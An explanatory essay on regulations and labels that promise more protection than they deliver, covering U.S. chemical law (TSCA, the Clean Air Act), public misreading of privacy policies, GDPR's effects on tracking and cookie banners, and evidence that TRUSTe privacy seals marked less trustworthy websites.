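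The EPA spent a decade preparing a rule, issued in 1989, to phase out nearly all asbestos products. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer. Their main objection was that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, when it should have examined the milder options in between and shown that they were inadequate. They also thought the EPA had paid too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, and that some of the benefits were too small to justify the cost. The EPA had estimated that banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives.

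If the regulator could not meet this standard of proof for asbestos, it could meet it for few other chemicals. In its first forty years, the Act led to restrictions on only about five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. Critics of symbolic laws often recommend letting the regulator balance health against cost, as Graham did for section 112. The 1976 Act already allowed this, so that permission is clearly not enough. Who has to prove what, and how thoroughly, matters at least as much.

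Congress rewrote the Act in 2016. The EPA no longer has to find the least burdensome measure, and it must now review existing chemicals and restrict those that pose an unreasonable risk. Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the EPA found that 1,2-dichloroethane, which manufacturers use mainly to make vinyl chloride, posed an unreasonable risk to workers under 15 conditions of use. The EPA did not consider cost in making that finding. The next step is a rule to address the risk.

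The first big rules under the reformed Act came in 2024, with mixed results. One banned 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers whose fumes have killed people working in enclosed spaces. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reports that in May 2025, under a new administration, the EPA told the Fifth Circuit it would no longer defend two of its legal positions. On September 15, 2026, the court struck down the rule and the risk finding behind it. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) explains that the court found the EPA's risk assessment arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence, a more demanding test than most agencies face. Companies no longer have to comply with the rule's bans or exposure limits, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026).

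The EPA's 2024 asbestos ban fared better in court, although the judges never decided whether the EPA had justified it. Two months after the methylene chloride decision, the same court dismissed every challenge to the ban, which covers the remaining uses of chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still in use in the United States. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, held that none of the challengers had standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that would entitle them to sue. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal, and notes that asbestos already in place remains unregulated. American companies had given up most uses of asbestos long before the ban, largely because injured workers sued them, so lawsuits probably did more than the Act to reduce the risk.

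Other courts have pushed the EPA to do more. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the rule did not adequately address exposure through waste, recycling and sewage sludge, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*. The rule remains in force while the agency reconsiders it.

Much of the work is still unfinished ten years after the reform. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the EPA still had to finalize rules for three chemicals and propose them for fourteen others. The agency has also proposed to leave some uses and exposures out of its evaluations if it thinks them unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). That could save time for the most serious hazards, but it could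 also reduce the number of risks on record without making any chemical safer. The Senate has also been considering an overhaul of the Act, and SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged senators not to weaken it.

### In defense of impossible laws

Giovinazzo accepts that nobody can carry out the Clean Air Act as written, but argues that Congress wrote it that way on purpose. Legislators knew that industry would fight each rule by citing cost, uncertainty and technical difficulty, so they bound future officials in advance, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast before he heard the sirens. Giovinazzo also compares the Act with the First Amendment, which forbids any law abridging the freedom of speech. Courts still allow laws against perjury and fraud, but the absolute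 wording makes new restrictions harder to justify.

Giovinazzo's main example is Section 109 of the Act, which covers common pollutants. It requires the EPA to set air quality standards on health grounds alone, even though many of these pollutants have no known safe level. Congress learned this from a scientific report before it revised the Act in 1977. A House committee called the safe threshold "a necessary myth", and Congress made the wording stricter. In 2001 the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets these standards.

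Judges can enforce wording of this kind. The EPA once gave the Washington, D.C. area extra time to meet its ozone standard because pollution blowing in from other states made the deadline impossible. The Sierra Club sued, and in a case decided in 2002 the court refused to allow the extension without the stricter controls that the Act required in exchange. A more recent case fits the theory even better, since the agency itself wanted a weaker rule. In June 2026 an appeals court rejected the EPA's attempt to abandon a 2024 limit on soot. Daly (2026) reports in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* that the agency had argued its previous leaders acted unreasonably by ignoring the cost to business.

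The air also became much cleaner. Giovinazzo reports that emissions of the six common pollutants fell 48% between 1970 and 2002, while the economy grew 164%. The EPA has estimated that the Act brought health benefits worth $22.2 trillion between 1970 and 1990, at a direct cost of about $500 billion. The agency was assessing its own work, and some of the improvement might have happened anyway, but the benefits estimate would have to be more than 40 times too high for the costs to exceed the benefits. In 2002, 146 million Americans still lived in areas that failed at least one of the standards.

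These results show that the Act as a whole reduced risk, but not that its impossible wording was responsible. They also come from section 109, not section 112. Two differences between the sections may explain why only section 109 worked well. First, under section 109, health alone determines how clean the air should be, but the EPA and the states can consider cost in deciding how to meet that standard. Section 112 turned the health standard directly into a limit on each plant, so the EPA could not openly consider cost. Second, the EPA had to review its standards for the common pollutants every five years, but it could put off its duties under section 112 by not listing a chemical. An ambitious goal seems to work best when the agency has to act on it and has some freedom in how to meet it.

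The failed laws may also have helped reformers pass better ones, because the long record of inaction was evidence that the old designs did not work. The 1990 amendments kept a health test as a second stage, and the 1996 pesticide law replaced a ban that covered part of the food supply with a health standard for all of it. But people were breathing the unregulated pollutants in the meantime.

Giovinazzo admits that Congress gave up some transparency in exchange for stronger rules. Officials have to consider cost while denying that they do. A citizen who believes the statute will think that air meeting the standard is harmless, which the legislators who wrote it knew was false. The law may therefore have lowered the risk but left people underestimating the risk that remained.

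### What people believe about chemical testing

Many Americans think that somebody has checked the chemicals around them. In a 2022 poll of 1,200 registered voters for a research program at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), 49% said that the chemicals in food and consumer products had been tested for safety. UCSF's *Voters Agree on Need for More Protections from Chemicals* (2022) says that "this is not true". That is broadly right about the thousands of industrial chemicals that the 1976 Act left on the market, but it is too sweeping, because companies must show that some food additives are safe before selling them.

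PRHE's *Public Opinion on Chemicals*, which presents results from the same poll, reports that 54% of voters thought chemical regulations were not strong enough, 21% thought they were about right and 10% thought they were too strong. Some 92% agreed that the government should require proof of safety before a product goes on sale. Voters can evidently believe that tests take place and still want much stricter ones.

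A larger survey by Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) and the polling company Ipsos found even less satisfaction. They questioned 5,357 adults in October 2025, and 13% said enough was being done to make sure the chemicals in everyday products are safe, while 16% said the government was doing enough to identify and regulate harmful ones. Most (76%) were very or somewhat concerned about exposure to chemicals through food.

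The share of respondents in the Pew survey who trusted products to be safe was probably nearer to 17% than to 49%, although the two figures come from different questions. Asked whether they wanted more information about chemicals, 17% said that they did not need it because they trusted the products to be safe. The higher figure is the share who chose the statement that cost matters most when they shop "because I trust that what is out there is safe". This is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than it looks, because people who are short of money may have chosen the statement for the part about cost.

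People may therefore overestimate how much testing is done while having little confidence in the overall system. The polls cannot show whether a law caused the mistaken belief, because neither compared opinion before and after a law took effect. Shoppers who had never heard of the Toxic Substances Control Act might still assume that stores would not sell untested products. The strong public demand for more regulation also suggests that fifty years of ambitious statutes have not made people complacent. The three laws are good evidence that a law can promise safety and deliver weak protection, but they do not show that the promise raises public confidence.

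## Privacy policies that people read as promises

Privacy researchers have asked Americans specifically about privacy policies, whereas the chemical polls asked about products in general. For years, most of the Americans who gave an answer believed that a privacy policy provided protection that it does not.

A privacy policy describes what personal information a website or app collects, how it uses that information and who else receives it. Most US privacy law relies on notice-and-consent. The company gives notice by posting its policy, and people usually consent just by using the site, whether or not they have read the policy. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues explain in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023) that a company may generally do what it discloses, including selling people's data. There are exceptions. Some states, for instance, require companies to ask before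 collecting sensitive information such as a person's sexual orientation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy. But a privacy policy discloses what a company does and need not limit it, so a company whose policy says it sells data can sell that data without breaking the policy.

The FTC did much to spread privacy policies. In 1998 it reported that only 14% of 1,400 US websites told visitors what they did with their data. By 2001, according to another study, 77% of sites had posted a privacy policy. *Persistent Misperceptions* (2018), which recounts this history, notes that the FTC had suggested the title "information practice statement". It suggests companies may have preferred "privacy policy" because it was ambiguous. It also cites an estimate that reading every policy one comes across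 would take 25 days a year, so most people have only the title to go by. Joseph Turow told the Pew Research Center for *Half of online Americans don't know what a privacy policy is* (2014) that people assume a document with that name "protects your privacy".

### What Americans think the label means

*Persistent Misperceptions* compares six national surveys of internet users. Turow's department, the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania, ran five of them, and Pew ran the other. Each survey gave respondents a false statement about what it means when a website or company has a privacy policy.

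| Year | Survey | The false statement, in brief | Share who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Annenberg | The site will not share my information | 59% |
| 2005 | Annenberg | The site will not share my information | 71% |
| 2009 | Annenberg | The site cannot share it without my permission | 73% |
| 2012 | Annenberg | The site cannot share it without my permission | 65% |
| 2014 | Pew | The company keeps everything it collects confidential | 54% |
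| 2015 | Annenberg | The site will not share it without my permission | 63% |

Differences in wording probably explain some of the variation, since Pew's statement was the most sweeping and the fewest people accepted it. The questions from 2009, 2012 and 2015 were nearly identical, so the fall from 73% to 63% is better evidence that understanding improved. Men, college graduates and people earning $100,000 or more did somewhat better, but most people in every group were wrong.

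The percentages leave out everyone who was unsure, which makes the improvement look steadier than it was. Among all the people in each Annenberg survey, the share who accepted the statement fell from about 62% in 2009 to 53% in 2012, then rose to 58% in 2015.

In 2022 the Annenberg team asked 2,014 adults whether the 2015 statement was true. Of these, 33% said it was true, 44% correctly said it was false and 23% did not know. The team reported that 56% got it wrong, but that figure includes the people who did not know. Among those who answered true or false, the group used in the earlier comparison, 43% were wrong, which is 20 points lower than in 2015. It is hard to say how much of that drop is real. Nearly everyone took the 2022 survey online, whereas the earlier Annenberg surveys were telephone interviews, and people may find it easier to admit ignorance online than to an interviewer.

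The 2022 survey also found that many people misunderstood the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, the main US law on medical privacy. The law does not stop exercise or fertility apps from selling their users' data to marketers. Only 18% of people knew this, while 37% thought the law prevented such sales.

Yet only 14% of respondents believed that companies would use personal data with respondents' best interests in mind, and 80% thought it naive to expect to be able to protect their own data reliably online. In addition, 79% said it was urgent for Congress to regulate how digital companies use personal information. The chemical polls found a similar mix of mistaken belief and low confidence.

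### Satisfaction with the law

People who misread the label were more satisfied with the protection they had. In 2009, 62% of them agreed that existing laws and organizational practices gave consumers a reasonable level of privacy protection, compared with 44% of those who read the label correctly. In 2012, the figures were 62% and 40%. Turow and colleagues had predicted the link, and they argue that the confusion may affect how people act as citizens as well as online. If they are right, privacy policies, which companies write for themselves, have quieted people who might otherwise have demanded more, as Edelman thought state utility commissions did.

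The surveys cannot show which belief causes the other. Thinking that a privacy policy forbids sharing gives people a reason to consider the law adequate, but people who already consider the law adequate have as much reason to assume that a document with this name forbids sharing. A trusting temperament or a lack of interest in the subject could also lead to both answers. Each survey used a new sample, so the results cannot show whether people who learned what the label means then changed their minds about the law. An experiment could test whether correcting the first belief changes the second by explaining the label to a random half of the respondents and then asking everyone about the law.

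Malhotra and colleagues showed in experiments that voluntary restraint by companies reduces demand for regulation. That makes it more plausible that the label "privacy policy" leaves people satisfied, although the subjects were reacting to real limits on pollution, not to a misleading title.

Even if the label caused the whole difference, correcting the mistake would not have suddenly turned the public against the law. About 57% of the people who answered both questions in 2009 were satisfied. If everyone who misread the label had come to think like those who understood it, 44% would have been satisfied.

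### The feeling of control

Misplaced confidence is more harmful if it changes what people do. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested this in three experiments with university students, reported in *Misplaced Confidences* (2013). They distinguished controlling the release of information from controlling its use. A social network lets people choose who sees a photograph, but not what a friend does with it afterwards. The researchers suspected that people who control the release pay too little attention to the use.

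In the first experiment, 132 students answered up to 40 questions, some of them intrusive, for what they believed would be a new campus networking site. The researchers told one group that the site would publish every profile and the other that it would publish a random half. Students in the second group had a smaller risk of exposure but less control over whether it happened. They answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

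Students in the second group held back mainly on sensitive matters. They wrote about as much as the others in reply to open-ended questions about their courses, so knowing that few people would see their profiles does not seem to have made them try less hard.

The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience. Some students learned that only other students could see the site, and others that faculty could see it too. Adding the faculty made students noticeably less willing to answer intrusive questions when publication was a matter of chance, but it made much less difference when publication was certain. Control over the release apparently distracted them from who would be reading.

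The third experiment gave people more control instead of less, which is closer to what privacy rules try to do. The researchers asked 134 students about behavior such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, and told them they planned to publish the answers without names. One group read that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer, so they could keep anything private by skipping the question. In other groups, the researchers could publish answers only if the students ticked a box.

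The box gave the students little extra power, but it made them more forthcoming. A single box covering all the answers raised the share of questions that students both answered and agreed to have published by about 25 percentage points, and a separate box for each question raised it by about 36. Everyone who saw a single box ticked it. In one group the researchers also asked to publish each student's sex, age and country of birth, which would make it much easier to work out who had said what, and every student agreed.

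Brandimarte and colleagues compare this to drivers who take more risks because they are wearing seat belts, and Viscusi's lulling effect is the same idea applied to medicine bottles. As evidence that the students made a mistake, Brandimarte and colleagues point out that they responded strongly to a tick box and hardly at all to a real increase in the risk of identification. They do not claim that the students revealed too much, since there is no objective standard for that.

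The experiments did not involve privacy policies or any law, and students filling in a survey on campus may be unusually relaxed. The same paper also cites earlier work in which assurances of privacy made people say less, presumably by reminding them that there was something to worry about. A notice that covers half the screen might have this effect, though a privacy policy that nobody opens probably won't.

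### What the European law changed

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, not just to describe how they use it. For advertising that tracks people from site to site, companies normally have to ask first, and people must be free to refuse. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The GDPR and an older EU directive on cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a returning browser, led to the consent banners that visitors now see on European websites.

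Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024) counted the trackers on 294 online publishers' sites between May 2017 and December 2019 for *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*. Trackers are software that collects data about what visitors do. The average EU publisher had 16.6 trackers before the law and 22.8 after it, while the average for publishers elsewhere rose from 9.3 to 19.4. If EU publishers had added as many as the others, they would have had 26.7, so the law's estimated effect is about four fewer trackers per publisher, or 15%. The reduction was clearest for the most invasive trackers, which collect and share personal data. The law had little effect on advertising trackers.

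The estimate depends heavily on what would have happened without the law. Publishers outside the EU started with far fewer trackers and may have been catching up, in which case the GDPR did less than the figure suggests. But if EU publishers would otherwise have doubled their trackers, as publishers outside the EU did, the law did far more. The law also affected the comparison group, because it protects Europeans who visit foreign sites. Of six other studies summarized in an earlier version of the paper, from 2021, three found that tracking fell at first and then rose again, and two found no significant change.

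More recent evidence suggests a larger difference. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) used automated browsers in ten countries to visit the same popular websites. The browsers recorded an average of 4.8 tracker connections per site in Germany and Spain, about half the average of 9.7 in the eight countries outside the EU. Since the sites were the same, the visitor's location must have made the difference, and the law is the most likely reason. But advertising markets also differ between countries, and the study cannot show how large the gap was before 2018.

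Enforcement seems to matter as much as wording. Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa also require consent before tracking, but their regulators have done little to enforce this, and browsers there recorded more tracking than in Germany or Spain. By March 2026, EU authorities had imposed 833 fines, totaling about €3 billion, on companies that lacked a sufficient legal basis for using data.

These browsers did not click on anything, and most of the protection disappears when a person clicks "accept". *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) covers 2,061 websites from the United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU. Accepting cookies increased tracking about fivefold. How much the law protects people therefore depends on whether they can easily refuse and whether refusing works.

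Refusing cookies has become easier. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived web pages from 30 European countries for *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*. Among 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 3% in September 2018 to 31% in September 2024. The archives failed to reproduce nearly half of the banners the researchers found by hand, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

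Regulators probably deserve some of the credit. On December 31, 2021, the French authority penalized Google and Meta for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them, and many French sites added reject buttons over the next nine months. The authority's written recommendation two years earlier had not led to a similar jump. Across countries, however, compliance correlated more strongly with published guidance (0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (0.42). That may be partly because regulators that publish guidance are also active in other ways. One of the paper's authors works for the French authority.

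Many banners still break the rules. In the British study, a third of the sites with a banner offered no direct way to refuse, and another 17% made the reject option less prominent. *Breaking the illusion* (2025) examined consent forms, such as those on sign-up pages, and found violations in 94% of them, though these included leaving out details about how to withdraw consent as well as denying people a choice.

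A site whose reject button does nothing is worse than a site without one, because it makes a false promise. Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite a 2023 study of 97,000 websites by Bouhoula and colleagues, which found that 65% of the sites with a reject option placed advertising or analytics cookies after the visitor had refused.

### Did Europeans become more trusting?

The best evidence on trust comes from Germany, where Bauer, Gerdon and colleagues (2021), in *Did the GDPR increase trust in data collectors?*, surveyed a panel around the date the law took effect. They also ran an experiment that gave some respondents information about the law. Neither supported the idea that the law had raised trust. The experiment is especially relevant to the expressive theory of law because people can learn from a law only if they have heard of it, and the researchers made sure that some respondents had.

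Castro and Chivot (2019), arguing against regulation like the GDPR, noted that Europeans' trust in the internet was at its lowest in a decade a year after the law took effect. They concluded that the law had done nothing for consumer trust. The figure is weak support for that conclusion, because trust in the internet depends on fraud and false news as well as on privacy. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, had also broken two months before the law took effect, and trust might have fallen further without the GDPR.

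On this evidence, tracking became somewhat less intensive than it would otherwise have been, but trust did not rise. People have no easy way to notice that a page has contacted 23 trackers instead of 27. They do see the banner, which may remind them that companies want their data.

Bauer and colleagues measured trust in 2018, when only about 3% of the banners in the archive study offered a real choice. The biggest improvements came in 2022 and 2024. A survey taken now might instead find that trust had risen with protection after a delay of several years, or that people had stopped noticing the banners.

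Whether the change brought Germans' trust in data collectors closer to what actual practice justified depends on where that trust started. If Germans trusted data collectors too much before 2018, better practice with no rise in trust narrowed the gap. If they trusted them too little, the gap widened even though Germans became safer. Researchers could begin to find out by asking Europeans how often they think a website complies when they click "reject". According to figures from Bouhoula and colleagues, the right answer was about one time in three.

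## Privacy seals that certified less trustworthy websites

Companies write their own privacy policies, so visitors who are wary of a website may want an outside check. In the late 1990s, several organizations began offering privacy seals, logos that a website could display once the organization had certified that it met certain rules. In 2006, an economist found that sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe's, were less trustworthy on average than sites without it.

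### What the certifiers checked

The industry consortium CommerceNet and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, founded TRUSTe as a nonprofit in 1997. BBBOnLine, a subsidiary of the Council of Better Business Bureaus, launched a rival privacy seal in March 1999. Both charged the websites they certified. BBBOnLine's yearly fee ranged from $150 for the smallest companies to $3,000 for those with sales above $2 billion. By 2009 the top fees were $7,000 at BBBOnLine and $7,999 at TRUSTe. A certifier that depends on such fees earns money only from the applicants it accepts, which is why some reformers want to change who pays auditors.

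TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy. From December 1998 its license agreement also set standards for telling visitors how a site used their data, giving them a choice about that use, letting them see the data and keeping it secure. TRUSTe monitored changes to members' privacy statements and planted traceable records in their databases to check whether they honored removal requests. It could send in an outside auditor if it suspected a violation. BBBOnLine had applicants complete a detailed questionnaire and join a local Better Business Bureau, which meant having a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

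### Why the FTC backed the seals

In July 1999 the FTC advised Congress on whether online privacy needed a general law. Its staff report, *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), called self-regulation "the least intrusive and most efficient means" of ensuring fair practices in a fast-changing industry. The report said that seals would give consumers an easy way to find well-run sites, and that greater confidence would lead them to buy more online. It concluded that legislation was "not appropriate at this time". The commissioners approved the report 3 to 1.

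The evidence behind this advice was thin. Landesberg and Mazzarella took their descriptions of the two programs mostly from the programs' own websites and their staff's public statements. BBBOnLine had certified just 42 sites and had not yet introduced the outside verification it had promised. Landesberg and Mazzarella acknowledged that it was too early to judge how well the seals would work. They relied on two surveys by Mary Culnan, a Georgetown University professor, for evidence that websites were improving. Chalmers, a technology reporter, pointed out that TRUSTe and BBBOnLine were among the surveys' funders.

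The FTC changed its mind within a year, and its commissioners voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a privacy law, which Congress did not pass. For the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), staff had looked for seals on busy commercial sites and found them on only 8% of a random sample. Of the 27 sites with seals in that sample, 52% addressed notice, choice, access and security at least in part, compared with 20% of all the sampled sites that collected personal data. But staff had read the sites' promises without testing whether the sites kept them.

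### When a seal should raise confidence

Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, did test what sites did. Edelman was an economist at Harvard, and is not the Murray Edelman who wrote about symbolic politics. His test starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. If *t* means that a site is trustworthy and *s* means that it has a seal, the rule is:

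P(t | s) = P(s | t) × P(t) ÷ P(s)

P(t) is the share of all sites that are trustworthy, which is a sensible visitor's estimate before looking for a seal. P(s) is the share of all sites that have the seal, and P(s | t) is the share of trustworthy sites that have it. P(t | s) is the probability that a site with the seal is trustworthy.

A seal should raise confidence in a site only if trustworthy sites receive it more often than untrustworthy sites do. The seal is good news only if P(t | s), the probability that a site with the seal is trustworthy, is greater than P(t), the probability that any given site is. By Bayes' rule, this requires P(s | t) to be greater than P(s), so trustworthy sites must have the seal more often than sites in general. The rate for sites in general is a weighted average of the rates for trustworthy and untrustworthy sites, so the trustworthy sites can be above it only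 if the untrustworthy ones are below it.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 websites are trustworthy. The table shows how three certifiers might hand out their seals.

| | Careful certifier | Random certifier | Lax certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites with the seal | 180 of 900 (20%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Untrustworthy sites with the seal | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
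| Sealed sites that are trustworthy | 180 of 190 (95%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 110 (82%) |

A visitor who ignored the seals would estimate a 90% chance that a site is trustworthy. The careful certifier's seal should raise that estimate to 95%, and the lax certifier's should lower it to 82%. Most of the lax certifier's members are still respectable, so a list of respectable members is no evidence that a seal is worth anything.

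A certifier could end up in the last column through adverse selection, in which less trustworthy firms are more eager to get the certificate. The same thing can happen in insurance, where bad drivers may want more coverage than good ones. A shady website has more to gain than an honest one from looking respectable, and if the certifier hardly checks, the seal is no harder for it to get.

### Half a million websites

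Edelman compared a list of about half a million popular websites, obtained from a large US internet provider, with the membership lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. To judge which sites were trustworthy, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It used a virtual computer to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

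| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. The odds that a site picked at random from the list was trustworthy were about 39 to 1. For a site with the seal, they were about 17 to 1. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, but a well-informed visitor would have become more cautious on seeing it.

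The difference remained statistically significant after Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. He also considered whether TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. Among sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups, the estimated effect of the seal was about a third smaller but still negative and significant. Complexity therefore probably explains some but not all of the gap.

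Edelman credited BBBOnLine's better result to its closer examination of applicants, but the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. If four more of its 287 members had failed, its rate would have been about the same as everyone else's. The positive effect was not statistically significant in any of his models, and among the more complicated sites the estimate was negative but also not significant. The data show no clear adverse selection at BBBOnLine, but they are weak evidence that its seal was informative. The program was also slow, with only 631 certificates issued and a backlog of applicants, and it later closed to new applicants.

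Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The company sold protection from unsafe websites, so it stood to benefit from a finding that a rival source of reassurance was unreliable. False alarms by its software could produce this result alone only if they were more common among TRUSTe's members. If SiteAdvisor wrongly failed good sites at the same rate in both groups, the groups would look more alike than they were.

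A more serious problem is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's seal mainly required a site to disclose what it did with personal data. It did not restrict how many emails a site sent or whether the site offered advertising software, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replied that visitors do not know these distinctions and take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. That is plausible, given how many Americans thought the words "privacy policy" meant a promise not to share their data. His study is therefore good evidence about whether the seal should have reassured an ordinary visitor, but much weaker evidence about whether TRUSTe enforced its own rules.

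TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received about members since January 2003 required a member to change anything. In ten years, it had reported revoking two certificates.

### TRUSTe's reply

In September, TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion. It wrote that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. If so, the seal may have improved its members' privacy practices even though the members remained worse than average in other ways. TRUSTe called SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It wrote that SiteAdvisor sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy, whereas an accreditation program like its own would err on the side of rating them as trustworthy. It also listed well-known members, including Apple, Disney and Pfizer.

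Edelman had named four members with especially bad practices. One was Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent and disguised itself as a printer driver to avoid removal. Another, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and one email address submitted to it received 485 emails a week from various senders. TRUSTe replied that these two were no longer members. It had never certified the third, Funwebproducts, and blamed a database error for the listing. It planned to review the software of the fourth, Webhancer.

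In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman answered that Maxmoolah had been certified for more than 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that their practices had been bad all along. Some false listings had stayed up for 17 months or longer. A TRUSTe representative wrote in a comment under TRUSTe's reply that some companies had left the program because Edelman had pointed them out, which supports his view that outsiders were finding the problems.

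The two sides also disagreed about Gratis Internet, a company that sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to. Edelman complained that TRUSTe had investigated the company in 2004 and cleared it. TRUSTe pointed out that it had publicly expelled Gratis before New York's attorney general sued. If both are right, TRUSTe did act, but late.

### Other studies of certification

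Studies from before 2006 had reached different conclusions. Edelman cites Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon, who scored 200 sites by hand and found that the policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. Karim Jamal and colleagues found that certifications tended to deliver what they promised, but they looked at only 34 well-known sites.

*Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security* (Listokin, 2015) compared about 10,000 popular sites in 2007 and 2015. Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more likely than others to get a good score from TrustGauge, a commercial index of trustworthiness, which appeared to contradict Edelman's results. They were also more likely to have suffered a data breach. Sites with the seal tended to be larger, which explains much of both differences, since large sites tend to score well on the index and to have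 more reported breaches.

Listokin then matched certified sites with uncertified ones of similar traffic and industry and compared how each group had changed. Sites that gained the seal after 2007 became almost 5% less likely to get a good score, relative to their matches. Sites that had the seal in both years showed no such decline. Certified sites in both groups became more likely to have had a breach. Listokin, who had a research grant from Google, acknowledged that TrustGauge was not designed to measure privacy and that the privacy ratings she compared hardly agreed with one another. She found no sign that the seal made sites better, and only tentative evidence that it made them worse.

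Adverse selection may not be the whole explanation. A company might also become less careful once it has the seal, which economists call moral hazard. Edelman compared sites at one point in time, so his figures cannot separate the two effects.

Certification of children's apps mattered more because a federal law backed it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) lets the FTC approve industry programs as "safe harbors", and a company that joins one may be disciplined by the program instead of investigated by the FTC. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, used an automated test on 5,855 popular free Android children's apps and found that most were potentially breaking the law, mainly because of software components supplied by other companies. Nazerian (2018), in *Why Some Children’s Apps Might Not Be as Safe as You Think*, reports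 that the 237 certified apps in the study were little different from the rest, and in some respects possibly worse. Parents therefore gained little from certificates that gave developers some protection from the regulator.

### How an uninformative seal survives

TRUSTe kept attracting and renewing hundreds of members a year, which Edelman took as a sign that its seal was persuasive. Websites can easily measure whether a seal brings in business by showing it to some visitors and not others, and they would presumably stop paying for one that visitors ignored. Edelman also cited research by Michael Baye and John Morgan, who found that merchants with seals on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers. Other studies of shoppers have been mixed, and some found no effect on purchases. The evidence that seals raised trust is weaker than the evidence that the sites holding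 them were less trustworthy. Researchers have since run direct experiments on labels for AI.

In the 2006 draft of *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman used two simple models to explain how a bad seal could last. One assumes that people learn slowly. A new certifier has to begin with good members, since nobody would come to respect a seal that appeared only on bad sites. Once it has a reputation, it can lower its standards and collect more fees while people are still learning of the change.

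Suppose a certifier's minimum standard is 90 out of 100 in its first year and 50 from then on, and people will respect the seal as long as they believe the minimum is at least 60. Each year, their new estimate of the minimum is 80% of last year's estimate plus 20% of the true standard. The estimate falls from 90 to 82, then to about 76, and first drops below 60 in the seventh year after the change. If people gave equal weight to last year's estimate and the true standard, it would drop below 60 in the third year.

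Slow learning alone would not make certified sites worse than the rest, because even a low standard keeps out the very worst. For that to happen, some good sites must decide not to apply. Edelman's other model explains why they might. It assumes a steady supply of naive users who believe in the seal, alongside experienced users who ignore it. A website gains from certification if:

visitors × share who are naive × extra chance that a naive visitor buys × profit per sale > cost of the seal

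Suppose an obscure site has a million visitors a year, 10% of them naive, and earns $10 on each sale. If the seal made the naive visitors one percentage point more likely to buy, the site would gain $10,000, which is more than TRUSTe's top fee of $7,999. A famous site with the same traffic might gain only a tenth as much, because naive visitors already trust it, and would do better without the seal.

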